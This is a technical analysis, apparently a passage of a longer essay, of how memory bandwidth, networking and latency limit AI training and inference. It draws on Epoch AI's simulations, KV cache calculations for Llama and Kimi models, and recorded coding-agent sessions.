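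Smaller pieces are a problem because arithmetic shrinks faster than data traffic. Multiplying two square matrices with *d* rows takes about 2*d*³ operations and moves about 3*d*² numbers, so halving *d* cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the traffic only to a quarter. On an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, the arithmetic and the traffic take equally long when *d* is about 900. With smaller matrices, the chip spends part of its time waiting for data from HBM.

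Larger training runs can leave each chip with less work per step. Suppose a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as many tokens. The run needs a hundred times as much computation, so it takes a hundred times as many chips to finish in the same period. If the batch stays the same size, each training step involves only ten times as much arithmetic, because it passes the same number of tokens through ten times as many weights. Each chip therefore does a tenth as much work per step as before.

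### Two limits

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count scaling as efficient until utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. In their simulations, the largest efficient three-month run on H100s is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for mixture-of-experts models. The limit for dense models is slightly higher on the older A100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because NVIDIA roughly tripled a server's arithmetic speed between the two generations but only about doubled its memory and network bandwidth.

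Training can scale past this limit, but less efficiently. Utilization falls with roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the chips still speeds up the run by a factor of 1.6 or 1.7.

Latency sets the harder limit. A training step passes through the layers one after another, forwards and then backwards, and no number of chips can make a single multiplication and its exchange of results instant. Epoch AI puts the minimum at 9 microseconds. With 120 layers, two multiplications per layer and two directions, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. Three months has room for about 1.8 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens per step, that is about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model of nearly 400 trillion weights. In general, the number of weights *N* can't exceed

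*N* = (*t* × *B*) ÷ (80 × *n* × *l*),

where *t* is the length of the run, *B* the batch size in tokens, *n* the number of layers and *l* the latency. Under the Chinchilla rule, this corresponds to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. More chips would not help beyond that point, so it would be a true end to scaling by this method.

The efficiency limit is more relevant to memory, and here Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also give a simplified formula. When bandwidth is the constraint and the weights are in HBM, their equations combine so that the largest efficient run is proportional to

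(network bandwidth)⁴ × (memory bandwidth)² ÷ (arithmetic speed)⁴.

Doubling memory bandwidth alone would raise the limit fourfold, and doubling network bandwidth alone would raise it sixteenfold. Doubling only the arithmetic speed would cut it to a sixteenth. So "data movement" here refers more to the network than to memory, and the figure of 10²⁸ FLOP is weak evidence for a memory wall in the narrow sense. Memory bandwidth can even stop being a constraint if each copy of the model is spread over enough chips for its weights and gradients to fit in their SRAM, because the chips then don't have to fetch them from HBM for every piece of the batch.

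### What different hardware would change

The simulations also cover H100s with better connections. The table gives the largest efficient three-month run in each case, in FLOP.

| Hardware | Dense models | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| H100s as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All latencies cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All chips linked as fast as those within one server | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
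| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Latencies cut to a tenth and unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

Either improvement alone gains a factor of at most 20, while the two together gain more than a thousand. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think even the tenfold cut in latency may be too optimistic. None of these cases improves memory alone, so the table doesn't isolate its effect.

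Hardware has already moved towards the third row. An H100 server links eight chips closely, and NVIDIA's GB200 racks link 72. If each closely linked group counts as one large chip, the simplified formula gives a rough update. Having nine times as many chips in each group raises the limit by a factor of 81, but the faster chips lower it. Each B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth, which reduces the limit by a factor of nearly five if the chip's link to the outside stays the same. Together, these changes raise the limit about 17 times, to near 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP for dense models. If the outside link were also twice as fast, bandwidth would stop being the main constraint, because latency starts to lower utilization at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

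The result could be off by an order of magnitude or two, as the researchers say their own estimates could be. But it suggests the original figure is already too low for the best hardware on sale, mainly because networking has improved.

### What larger batches would change

Both limits rise with the square of the batch size, because a larger batch gives each chip more work per step and reduces the number of steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a batch of 4 million tokens and a model with 100 layers in their simplified formulas. In their full simulation, they let the batch size grow slowly with the size of the run.

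Developers can't enlarge the batch at will, because beyond a "critical" size extra examples add little information about how the weights should change. One model of this, from McCandlish and colleagues in 2018, gives the improvement from a single step as

Δ*L* = Δ*L*max ÷ (1 + *B*noise/*B*),

where Δ*L*max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch and *B*noise is the critical size. A batch of exactly the critical size achieves half of the maximum. One four times as large achieves 80%, so it uses four times as many tokens for 1.6 times the progress.

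The forecast therefore depends heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows. The main estimate assumes that it grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a hundred times more compute allows a batch about twice as large. If it grows with the cube root, as researchers at DeepSeek reported, the efficiency limit rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. Epoch AI also tried a formula from another 2024 study, in which the critical size is 17.75 × *D*^0.47 for a run of *D* tokens. That puts the limit at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

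Later studies mostly support faster growth than the main estimate. *Power Lines* (2025) finds that the critical batch size follows a power law in the number of training tokens, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites earlier work in which most of the increase came from using more tokens rather than larger models. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size during training for models with 1 and 7 billion weights, and found that it was near zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off. Starting a run with small batches and enlarging them as it went on gave a slightly better result with 43% fewer steps. But these models are small, and a run of 10²⁸ FLOP is so much larger that even a well-measured trend might not hold at that scale.

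Evidence from a larger training run is also encouraging. *Dion3* (2026) reports that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.1 trillion weights, trained on batches of 67 million tokens. That is 16.75 times the assumed 4 million, which on its own would raise the limit about 280-fold. But Kimi uses only about one weight in 34 for each token, and in the simplified formula the limit falls in proportion to this sparsity, so the net gain is about eightfold. This may be too low, because the full simulation penalizes mixture-of-experts models less. The example shows that a developer could train a good model with batches of 67 million tokens, but not that this size was efficient.

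The limit also grows with the square of the run's length, so training for six months instead of three would quadruple it. Epoch AI notes that developers rarely train for longer than that, because their hardware and methods would be out of date by the end.

### When training runs might get there

When Epoch AI published its account in 2024, the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch expected runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 400 times as much, in around three years. At the growth rate Epoch gave, four to five times a year, that increase would take closer to four years.

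The starting point has since moved. The largest run for which Epoch AI now has an estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and it puts growth at about five times a year, with a 90% interval of four to six. From there, 10²⁸ is a factor of 20 away:

log(20) ÷ log(5) ≈ 1.9 years.

Given the interval for the growth rate, training runs would take 1.7 to 2.2 years from Grok 4's release in July 2025 to reach 10²⁸ FLOP, which puts that date in 2027. They would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP about five months later.

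This forecast is weak because both the starting point and the limit are uncertain. Grok 4 is only the largest run with a published estimate, and the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not disclosed their training compute. If one of them has already used 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, training would reach 10²⁸ just a year after that run. When training reaches the limit depends at least as much on the hardware. If the limit is 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the rough figure for 72-chip racks, training would reach it at the same growth rate about four years after Grok 4, in 2029. Larger batches would postpone it further.

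Developers might well decide that a larger run isn't worth the price before data movement makes it inefficient. At the rental prices of September 2024, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. At the same price per FLOP, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ would cost more than 20 billion dollars, and one of 3 × 10²⁹ more than 300 billion. Cheaper chips will lower these figures.

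### Failures, and runs across several buildings

The simulation leaves out chip failures, which are common enough to matter in training runs well below 10²⁸ FLOP. The chips' memory is one of the main causes of these failures.

Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, about one every three hours. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) recounts that HBM faults caused 17.2% of them and other GPU faults 30.1%. Meta's run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. According to TrendForce, Micron was still citing the 17% figure in August 2026 as a sign that reliance on HBM makes reliability harder to achieve.

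HBM failed slightly less often per server in a newer Meta training job than in the Llama 3 run, although it had become the most common cause of interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) attributes 155 interruptions, or 22.9%, to HBM in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. HBM's share rose largely because Meta had fixed other faults. For every thousand servers, the job had 2.3 interruptions a day, about 0.5 of them from HBM. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8 a day, about 0.65 of them from HBM, assuming eight chips per server. Even with these interruptions, the newer job spent 95–97% of its time on useful training.

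At 100,000 GPUs, Meta's engineers expected a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job took up to 10 minutes, which left only 44% of the time for training. Assuming the mix of causes stayed the same, eliminating HBM failures would lengthen the time between failures to about 23 minutes and raise the share spent training to 57%. Better software helped more than eliminating HBM failures would. Salpekar and colleagues divided the cluster into groups, each with its own copy of the model, so that the others could keep training while one group recovered. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

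In three months, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a thirtieth of 10²⁸. So failures would halve efficiency in much smaller training runs than data movement would. But engineers could largely avoid this loss by changing how the job recovers from failures.

The same system is evidence that one run can span several buildings. Messages between chips in different buildings took 30 times as long as messages within a rack. Meta kept each copy of the model within one building and sent only gradients between buildings, because data parallelism needs just one exchange per step and tolerates delay well. An ordinary step took about 20 seconds, more than 4,000 times the theoretical minimum of 4.3 milliseconds, which left plenty of room for slower messages. But the buildings were close together, and sites hundreds of kilometres apart would be a harder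 test. The team also tested its recovery method's effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and extrapolated from there.

### Reinforcement learning

All these calculations are for pre-training, in which a model learns from existing text. Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on memory because the model has to generate attempts at a task, which is decode work.

Researchers call this stage rollout, and it usually takes most of the time. It took 71% in *RollPacker* (2025), on a task where another model graded the answers, and 64% on average in *EfficientRollout* (2026), for a model with 7 billion weights. It took 62% in *TAILROLL* (2026) when answers could run to 16,000 tokens. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured lower shares in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, 49% for fairly short answers and 58% for long chains of reasoning,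 but they cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90%. The share clearly depends on answer length, and the models in these tests are probably much smaller than frontier models.

Not all of the time spent on generation is lost to memory. *SortedRL* (2026) attributes slow generation mainly to limited HBM bandwidth, but chips also wait for the slowest answers. In the *EfficientRollout* test, 99% of the answers were finished within 30 seconds, but the whole stage took about 88, so the system spent two-thirds of the stage generating the last 1%. These waits make the bandwidth problem worse, because a chip with only a few answers left still reads all its weights to produce a few tokens.

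Software can recover some of this time. *TAILROLL*, a method for handling the slowest answers, cut generation time by 34% and the whole training step by 22% in the test with 16,000 tokens. Faster memory could save a similar amount of time. If generation takes 70% of a step and is entirely bandwidth-bound, replacing H100s with H200s, which have 1.43 times the bandwidth, would shorten the step by about 21%.

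Reinforcement learning also loosens the limits in Epoch's analysis. Attempts at a task don't depend on one another, so a developer can generate them on separate groups of chips, even in distant buildings, and send back only the results. The groups need new weights from time to time, but they don't have to exchange data after every layer. A developer can collect more attempts by adding chips, so slow memory makes this work more expensive but doesn't cap how much of it can be done.

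The length of a single attempt is harder to work around. If every training step has to wait for an agent to finish an hour-long task, three months allows only about 2,200 steps, however many chips the developer buys. Many systems avoid the wait by starting new attempts before the old ones have finished, but Gholipour and colleagues point out that the model then learns partly from attempts by older versions of itself, which can distort training. Faster decoding would shorten each attempt, except for the time the agent spends waiting for its tools. For a single long attempt, decoding speed depends largely on memory bandwidth.

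## Calculations of how much memory inference needs

The memory and bandwidth needed for a long context depend heavily on the model's design. With one of the more compact designs, a current rack of 72 chips could hold nearly 3,000 contexts of 128,000 tokens each. But it could read only about a third of them fast enough to serve their users at the same time, unless each read yields several tokens.

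### The size of the cache

Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size of one session's cache in bytes as

2 × *L* × *n* × *d* × *s* × *w*,

where *L* is the number of layers, *n* the number of separate sets of keys and values in each layer, *d* the length of each key or value, *s* the number of tokens in the context and *w* the number of bytes per number. The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value.

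Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 8 sets of keys and values per layer, and each key or value is 128 numbers long. Storing these as 16-bit numbers takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token. A context of 128,000 tokens takes up 42 GB, more than half of an H100's memory, and a million tokens take 328 GB.

Llama 3 70B would need much more memory, 2.6 MB per token, if Meta had used the original form of attention, in which each of the model's 64 attention heads has its own keys and values. Meta instead used grouped-query attention, in which each group of eight heads shares one set. The older Llama 2 13B has no such sharing, so it needs 0.82 MB per token despite being less than a fifth of the size of Llama 3 70B.

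Multi-head latent attention, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, shrinks the cache further. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model learns to compress the keys and values of all the heads into one short list of numbers, the latent vector, and caches only that. For each token, DeepSeek's version stores 512 numbers per layer, plus 64 that record the token's position. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, also uses latent attention and has 61 layers, according to NVIDIA (2026). If each layer stores the same 576 numbers at one byte each, the cache takes up 61 × 576 = 35,136 bytes per token, or about 35 KB.

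| Model and cache format | Numbers per layer | Layers | Bytes per number | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 16-bit | 2,048 | 80 | 2 | 327,680 |
| Kimi K2.6, 16-bit | 576 | 61 | 2 | 70,272 |
| Kimi K2.6, 8-bit | 576 | 61 | 1 | 35,136 |

Llama's cache is 9.3 times as large as Kimi's. A factor of 2 comes from the number format, and storing Llama's cache in 8 bits would remove it. The remaining factor of 4.7 comes from the models' designs, since Llama stores 3.6 times as many numbers per layer and has somewhat more layers. Zhao and colleagues report that the cache of Qwen 2.5 72B, a grouped-query model, is also 4.7 times as large as DeepSeek-V3's when both are stored in 16 bits.

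In both designs, the cache still grows with every token. Some newer models avoid this growth in most of their layers. Kimi K3, for example, keeps a state of fixed size in those layers, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

### Arithmetic per byte of cache

The two designs also differ in how much arithmetic they do per byte read. In the original form of attention, a chip does only about one operation per byte of a 16-bit cache. Utilization in decode can then fall as low as 7%, according to *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025). Grouped-query attention raises the ratio to about 8 operations per byte in Llama 3 70B, because eight heads use each key and value that the chip fetches. That is still far below the 295 needed to make full use of an H100's arithmetic units.

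Batching can't close this gap. Singh calculates that at 128,000 tokens, the intensity of Llama's decode can't exceed 11.3 operations per byte however large the batch, even with the weights included. He concludes that decode is memory-bound "everywhere that matters". His figures come from specifications rather than measurements, but the margin for grouped-query models is so wide that this hardly affects the conclusion.

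Latent attention is a different case. Expanding every earlier token's latent vector at each step would be wasteful, so engineers fold the expansion into two matrix multiplications that the model does anyway for the newest token. The heads then work directly on the latent vectors. Each comparison gets longer, since it involves 512 numbers instead of 128, but all the heads use the same cached numbers. *GQLA* (2026) gives the cost per head as 2 × (2 × 512 + 64) = 2,176 operations for each cached token. With Kimi's 64 heads and an 8-bit cache, that is

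64 × 2,176 ÷ 576 ≈ 242 operations per byte.

A GB200 rack can do about 625 operations at 8-bit precision for each byte it reads from memory. In ordinary decode, Kimi's attention is still limited by memory bandwidth, but it falls short of that ratio by a factor of only about 2.6. Llama's attention, with its cache also at 8 bits, would fall short by a factor of nearly 40.

### Epoch's model of a 72-chip rack

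Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's newest NVIDIA chips could produce, to compare supply with demand. It supposes that all 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 serve Kimi K2.6 in racks of 72.

Kimi has a trillion weights, which take up 500 GB at 4 bits each, and uses 32 billion of them for each token. A GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of HBM, which it can read at 576 TB a second, and can do 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. Each request has 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. An input of 25,000 tokens is about average for coding agents. Each user must get at least 35 tokens a second.

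The model extends the roofline to whole requests and assumes that each stage takes as long as its arithmetic or its data movement, whichever is longer. This assumption is reasonable because a chip can fetch the next layer's weights while it computes the current layer.

For a batch of *B* users with 8,000 input tokens each, prefill takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per user. The rack reads the weights once for the whole batch, which takes 500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s = 0.87 milliseconds, and writing the caches takes almost no time. With more than one user, arithmetic therefore determines how long prefill takes.

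Decode has 1,000 steps, and at each step the rack reads all the weights and every user's cache. Over the whole answer, these reads take 868 + 0.5*B* milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 0.3*B* milliseconds, so decode is bandwidth-bound at every batch size.

**Chunked prefill** takes advantage of this imbalance. The arithmetic units have little to do during decode, so the software cuts new prompts into pieces and processes a piece alongside each decode step. If the work overlaps perfectly, Epoch AI puts the time for a complete cycle at whichever is longer of

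1.5*B* milliseconds of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds of data movement.

Memory time and arithmetic time are equal at about 870 users. Adding users raises total output up to that point, after which the arithmetic units are full and each new user only slows down the others. With 870 users, running prefill and decode one after the other would take about 2.2 seconds per cycle, compared with 1.3 seconds when they overlap. When the input is 25,000 tokens long, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 users.

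**Speculative decoding** can generate more than one token from each reading of the weights and caches. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. The main model accepts each guess with a probability that depends on how likely the token was under both models. At the first rejection, it replaces the rejected token and discards the remaining guesses. The resulting text has exactly the same distribution as text from the main model alone.

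Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the average number of tokens per pass as

(1 − *a*^*k*) ÷ (1 − *a*),

where *k* is the number of guesses and *a* the chance that the main model accepts each one. Four guesses with an 80% chance give 2.95 tokens per pass. That is close to the factor of 3 that Epoch AI assumes for decode, which translates into 1.6 to 2 times the throughput for whole requests, since prefill gets no faster. DeepSeek used a module inside the main model to guess one extra token. Zhao and colleagues report that 80–90% of its guesses were right and that generation was 1.8 times as fast.

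Checking guesses takes extra arithmetic, so the gain shrinks when the arithmetic units are already busy. Latent attention makes them busy sooner. *GQLA* calculates that on an H800, the version of the H100 that DeepSeek used, checking two tokens at once instead of one raises the time for DeepSeek-V3's attention from 2.82 to 4.61 microseconds. The speedup is therefore about 1.22 times instead of the ideal 2.

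### Fitting the model to benchmark runs

Epoch AI calculates that a GB200 rack handling short requests produces about 610,000 output tokens a second, before any correction for real-world losses. It then adjusts its calculation to match 111 runs from InferenceX, a public benchmark by SemiAnalysis. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic architecture as K2.6.

The adjustment has three parts. Chips achieve 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, and each step takes an extra 5 milliseconds however many users there are. This brings a GB200 rack down to about 400,000 tokens a second. For all the racks together, the results are:

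| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

The 30% figure also includes the time chips spend exchanging data, which the model doesn't represent separately, so it is weaker evidence of trouble with memory than it looks. The fit is least certain for the cases that matter most here. Before the adjustment, the model overestimated the benchmark results fivefold on average, though by less at high throughput. The largest runs used far fewer chips than a full rack. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists fixed-length tests with at most 8,000 input tokens, so the same efficiencies may not hold at 128,000.

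Kimi is also only a stand-in for the leading closed models, whose designs are secret. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A closed model with a larger cache per token would need more bandwidth and capacity, so these figures would be too low for it.

### Checking Epoch's arithmetic

Some of the post's intermediate values are inconsistent. It gives the time for decode arithmetic as 0.3 milliseconds per user in one place and 0.5 in the equation for chunked prefill. Recalculating from its formulas gives about 0.3 milliseconds, but for all 1,000 tokens, not for each step as stated. With that value, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 1,090 users instead of 870, and a rack's maximum output rises from about 670,000 to 770,000 tokens a second.

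The cache is given as 280 MB at 8,000 tokens but 265 MiB (278 MB) at an average of 8,500, where it should be about 299 MB. Leaving the 64 position numbers out of the formula gives 265 in megabytes, not mebibytes. The website's formula for average context length gives 4,500 tokens, but the calculation uses 8,500. The Substack version of Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* has the correct formula and also uses 8,500. The uncorrected output of a rack is 610,000 tokens a second in one passage and 640,000 in another.

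None of this changes the results by more than a few tens of per cent. The claim that long requests are "more deeply memory-bound" is a bigger problem. In the post's own figures, the number of users at which arithmetic becomes the limit falls from 870 to 130 as the input grows. A rack has room for thousands of users with 25,000 tokens each, so it would normally run well above that number.

The next table uses the post's formulas to show how many milliseconds of a GB200 rack's time each user needs at each of the three lengths, at peak speed and without speculative decoding.

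| Input tokens | Prefill arithmetic | Decode arithmetic | Reading the cache | Users at which arithmetic takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1,050 |
| 25,000 | 5.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 180 |
| 128,000 | 102 | 2.9 | 7.8 | 9 |

Reading the cache takes 15 times as long at 128,000 tokens as at 8,000, but prefill arithmetic takes almost 100 times as long. In prefill, every input token is compared with the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input length. The table assumes that each token is compared with the whole input. If it counted only comparisons with earlier tokens, the crossovers would be about 1,340, 280 and 17 users, which is still a steep fall.

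The same formulas show which limit determines the worldwide results. The figures below are in billions of output tokens a second. They use the fitted efficiencies and leave out the fixed delay per step. Each range for arithmetic covers both ways of accounting for prefill.

| Input tokens | Epoch's result | Limit from arithmetic alone | Limit from bandwidth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 | 28–33 | 25 |
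| 25,000 | 6 | 6–8 | 8 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 | 0.4–0.6 | 1.7 |

At 8,000 tokens the two limits are close together. At 128,000, the arithmetic limit is less than half the bandwidth limit, and speculative decoding would widen the difference by raising the bandwidth limit up to threefold. The arithmetic column may overstate the limit, because it counts a GB300 rack as 1.5 GB200 racks, though the GB300 is hardly any faster at the 8-bit operations used for attention. So the estimate of 500 million tokens a second mostly reflects the arithmetic needed for prefill. This also explains why Epoch AI found that capacity for short and long requests would grow at nearly the same rate, about 3.4-fold a year, which is its growth rate for arithmetic.

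Agents could still be memory-bound because their requests can need less prefill than those in the model. The model treats every request as new, so the rack has to process all 128,000 input tokens. In an agent session, most of the context comes from earlier calls, and if the operator has kept the cache, only the new tokens need prefill.

By the same formulas, and assuming peak speeds, a call with a context of 128,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens of output is bandwidth-bound at any batch size if it adds fewer than about 6,000 new tokens. The threshold rises to about 18,000 with the fitted efficiencies, but drops to roughly 2,000 if speculative decoding is also used. Many agent calls probably fall below these thresholds. If so, the claim about memory holds for them, but 500 million tokens a second underestimates what the racks could produce for such sessions, perhaps by a factor of three or more.

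### The price of faster tokens

Epoch's model is about total output, with a minimum speed for each user. Ege Erdil, who also worked on the simulations of data movement in training, asked what it costs to generate one user's text faster. His model tries different batch sizes and ways of dividing a language model among chips, and finds the fastest setup at each price. The time per token is

communication time + the longer of (bytes read ÷ total bandwidth) and (operations ÷ total arithmetic speed).

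Adding chips shortens the second part, since each chip has less to read and calculate. But the chips have to combine their results about four times in every layer, which takes longer with more chips. Past a certain number, adding chips slows generation, so there is a maximum speed no matter how much a customer spends.

For short contexts, a simplified version of the model makes the minimum time per token roughly proportional to

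(layers × exchanges per layer × latency)^(2/3) × (bytes of weights ÷ bandwidth)^(1/3).

Doubling memory bandwidth would shorten this time by about 21%, while halving communication latency would shorten it by 37%, so Erdil names latency as the main obstacle to fast generation from short contexts. Groq's chips provide some real-world support. They have about 24 times the H100's memory bandwidth because they use SRAM, but in 2024 they generated text only two to three times as fast as the fastest NVIDIA services. That roughly matches the 2.9-fold speedup expected if speed grows with the cube root of bandwidth, as the 21% figure implies.

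The simplified model gives a maximum speed of 234 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B on H100s, reached with 26 chips. The fastest NVIDIA service at the time ran at about 150. A more detailed version, which uses communication delays from NVIDIA's software, could explain the observed speeds only if providers used speculative decoding or something similar. In that version, speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second and raises the price only from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens.

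Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek also found that the network limits the speed of a mixture-of-experts model more than memory does. They calculated a maximum of 67 tokens a second per user for DeepSeek-V3 with one expert per chip and ordinary network links. With the faster links inside a GB200 rack, the maximum rises to about 1,200. They describe the second figure as purely theoretical, and neither figure includes the extra time that long contexts take.

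Long contexts make memory bandwidth much more important. Erdil uses the example of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights and grouped-query attention, whose cache takes up about 360 KB per token. At 100,000 tokens, the chips read 36 GB of cache for every token of output. The weights are 244 GB, so with more than seven users, the caches account for most of the reading. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and reads 3.3 TB a second, the time spent reading caches costs

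36 GB × 1,000,000 ÷ 3.3 TB/s × $2 per hour ≈ $6.06 per million output tokens.

Neither a larger batch nor slower generation lowers this price. Mixing long requests with short ones can lower it by keeping the arithmetic units busy while the chips read the long caches, but Erdil expects only limited gains.

DeepSeek-V3's cache is about a sixth of the size per token, and in Erdil's model DeepSeek-V3 costs about a sixth as much as Mistral Large 2 to run slowly with a long context. He finds that with latent attention, inference is often limited by arithmetic at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. This agrees better with Epoch's falling crossover than with Epoch's description of long requests, although his result is for decode on H100s, not prefill. Model design therefore partly determines whether long contexts run into the memory wall.

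### Active and waiting sessions

Neither model covers agents that stop to wait for their tools. The following example isn't from Epoch AI or Erdil, but it uses Epoch's figures for Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack. Each session has a context of 128,000 tokens, so its cache takes up about 4.5 GB. After the weights, the HBM has room for

(13.4 TB − 0.5 TB) ÷ 4.5 GB ≈ 2,900 caches.

To give each user 35 tokens a second without speculative decoding, the rack has to read the weights and all the active caches 35 times a second. At 30% of its peak bandwidth, it can read

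(0.30 × 576 TB/s ÷ 35 − 0.5 TB) ÷ 4.5 GB ≈ 990 caches.

If all the sessions are generating text, the rack runs out of bandwidth when its memory is about a third full. Waiting sessions take up memory but use no bandwidth, so bandwidth is the limit unless fewer than about a third of the sessions in memory are active at any moment, in which case capacity is.

Kimi K2.6 accepts at most 256,000 tokens, but if a session could have a million, each cache would be about 35 GB. The rack could hold about 370 of them and read about 130 fast enough. Both numbers fall by a factor of 7.8, so the dividing line stays at a third.

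The results vary a good deal with the hardware and model. A GB300 rack has the same bandwidth but 20.7 TB of HBM, enough for about 4,500 caches of 128,000 tokens each. It can still serve only 990 active sessions, so the extra memory helps only if many sessions are waiting. A GB200 rack running Llama 3 70B with a 16-bit cache could hold about 320 sessions of that length and serve about 110 of them at a time.

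The example leaves out speculative decoding, which could make memory capacity the first limit instead of bandwidth. If each pass produces three tokens, the rack needs to read each cache only about 12 times a second, and bandwidth allows some 3,200 active sessions, slightly more than fit in memory. Attention arithmetic isn't the first limit in either case, since at 65% of peak speed it would allow about 6,000 sessions without speculative decoding and perhaps 4,400 with it. The example also ignores prefill, and processing new input would lower those numbers.

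These limits affect how many sessions can share a rack, which determines the cost of each, but they don't rule out very long contexts. A rack running a single million-token session could read the session's cache and the weights it needs in about 0.3 milliseconds, even at 30% of peak bandwidth. Epoch's fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step would slow that session far more than reading memory would.

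Erdil argues that capacity rarely constrains efficient inference on NVIDIA chips. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its entire 80 GB, so a service that generates more than about 41 tokens a second couldn't use more memory, because the chip wouldn't have time to read it. A GB200 rack at 30% of peak bandwidth takes 78 milliseconds to read all its memory, so the same argument applies above 13 passes a second. But the argument holds only if the chips read everything in memory on every pass, and they don't read the caches of waiting sessions.

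## Measurements of agent workloads on real hardware

An agent session can run short of arithmetic, bandwidth or memory capacity, depending on how many new tokens each call adds and how long the session waits for its tools. Recordings of real sessions suggest that the three limits are fairly close together on current hardware. In benchmarks that replay such sessions, recent chips serve many more agents than older ones, and the gap is wider than the difference in their 8-bit arithmetic speed would suggest.

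### What recorded sessions look like

SemiAnalysis recorded its own staff using coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex by routing their requests through a proxy server that logged each one. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that the collection covers more than 8,000 sessions, 3.4 million requests and 610 billion tokens, at a cost of over $3 million. That is about 400 requests per session and 180,000 tokens per request.

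SemiAnalysis published 393 of these sessions, with the following properties:

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Median input per request | 142,000 tokens |
| Median output per request | 444 tokens |
| Median wait before the next request | 3.84 seconds |
| Waits longer than a minute | about 10% |
| Sessions with at least one subagent | 175 of 393 |
| Median number of subagents in those sessions | 4 |
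| Median time that a subagent runs | 2.27 minutes |

A subagent is a helper with its own fresh context that the main agent starts for a narrow task. Several can run at once, and the main agent usually waits for them to finish before it continues.

When operators keep the KV cache between requests, it can supply more than 95% of the input. The main exception is a subagent's first request, which has little or nothing to reuse.

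These figures help to show whether real agent calls are bandwidth-bound, which the calculations for Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack left open. In those calculations, calls with 128,000 tokens of context were bandwidth-bound if they added fewer than about 18,000 new tokens, or roughly 2,000 with speculative decoding. When SemiAnalysis replayed the sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median input was 88,000 tokens and the longest tenth exceeded 272,000. The median output was 413 tokens and the longest tenth exceeded 2,200. For a busy server, averages matter more than medians, and a few very long requests pull the averages up. Input and output lengths both roughly follow a lognormal curve, which would put the average input near 130,000 tokens and the average output near 970.

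If 92–96% of the input comes from the cache, an average call adds about 5,000 to 10,000 new tokens. Memory bandwidth would then be the tighter limit, unless the model uses speculative decoding, in which case arithmetic would be. So the recorded sessions depend less on memory bandwidth than one might expect from their long contexts, at least for a model with a compact cache.

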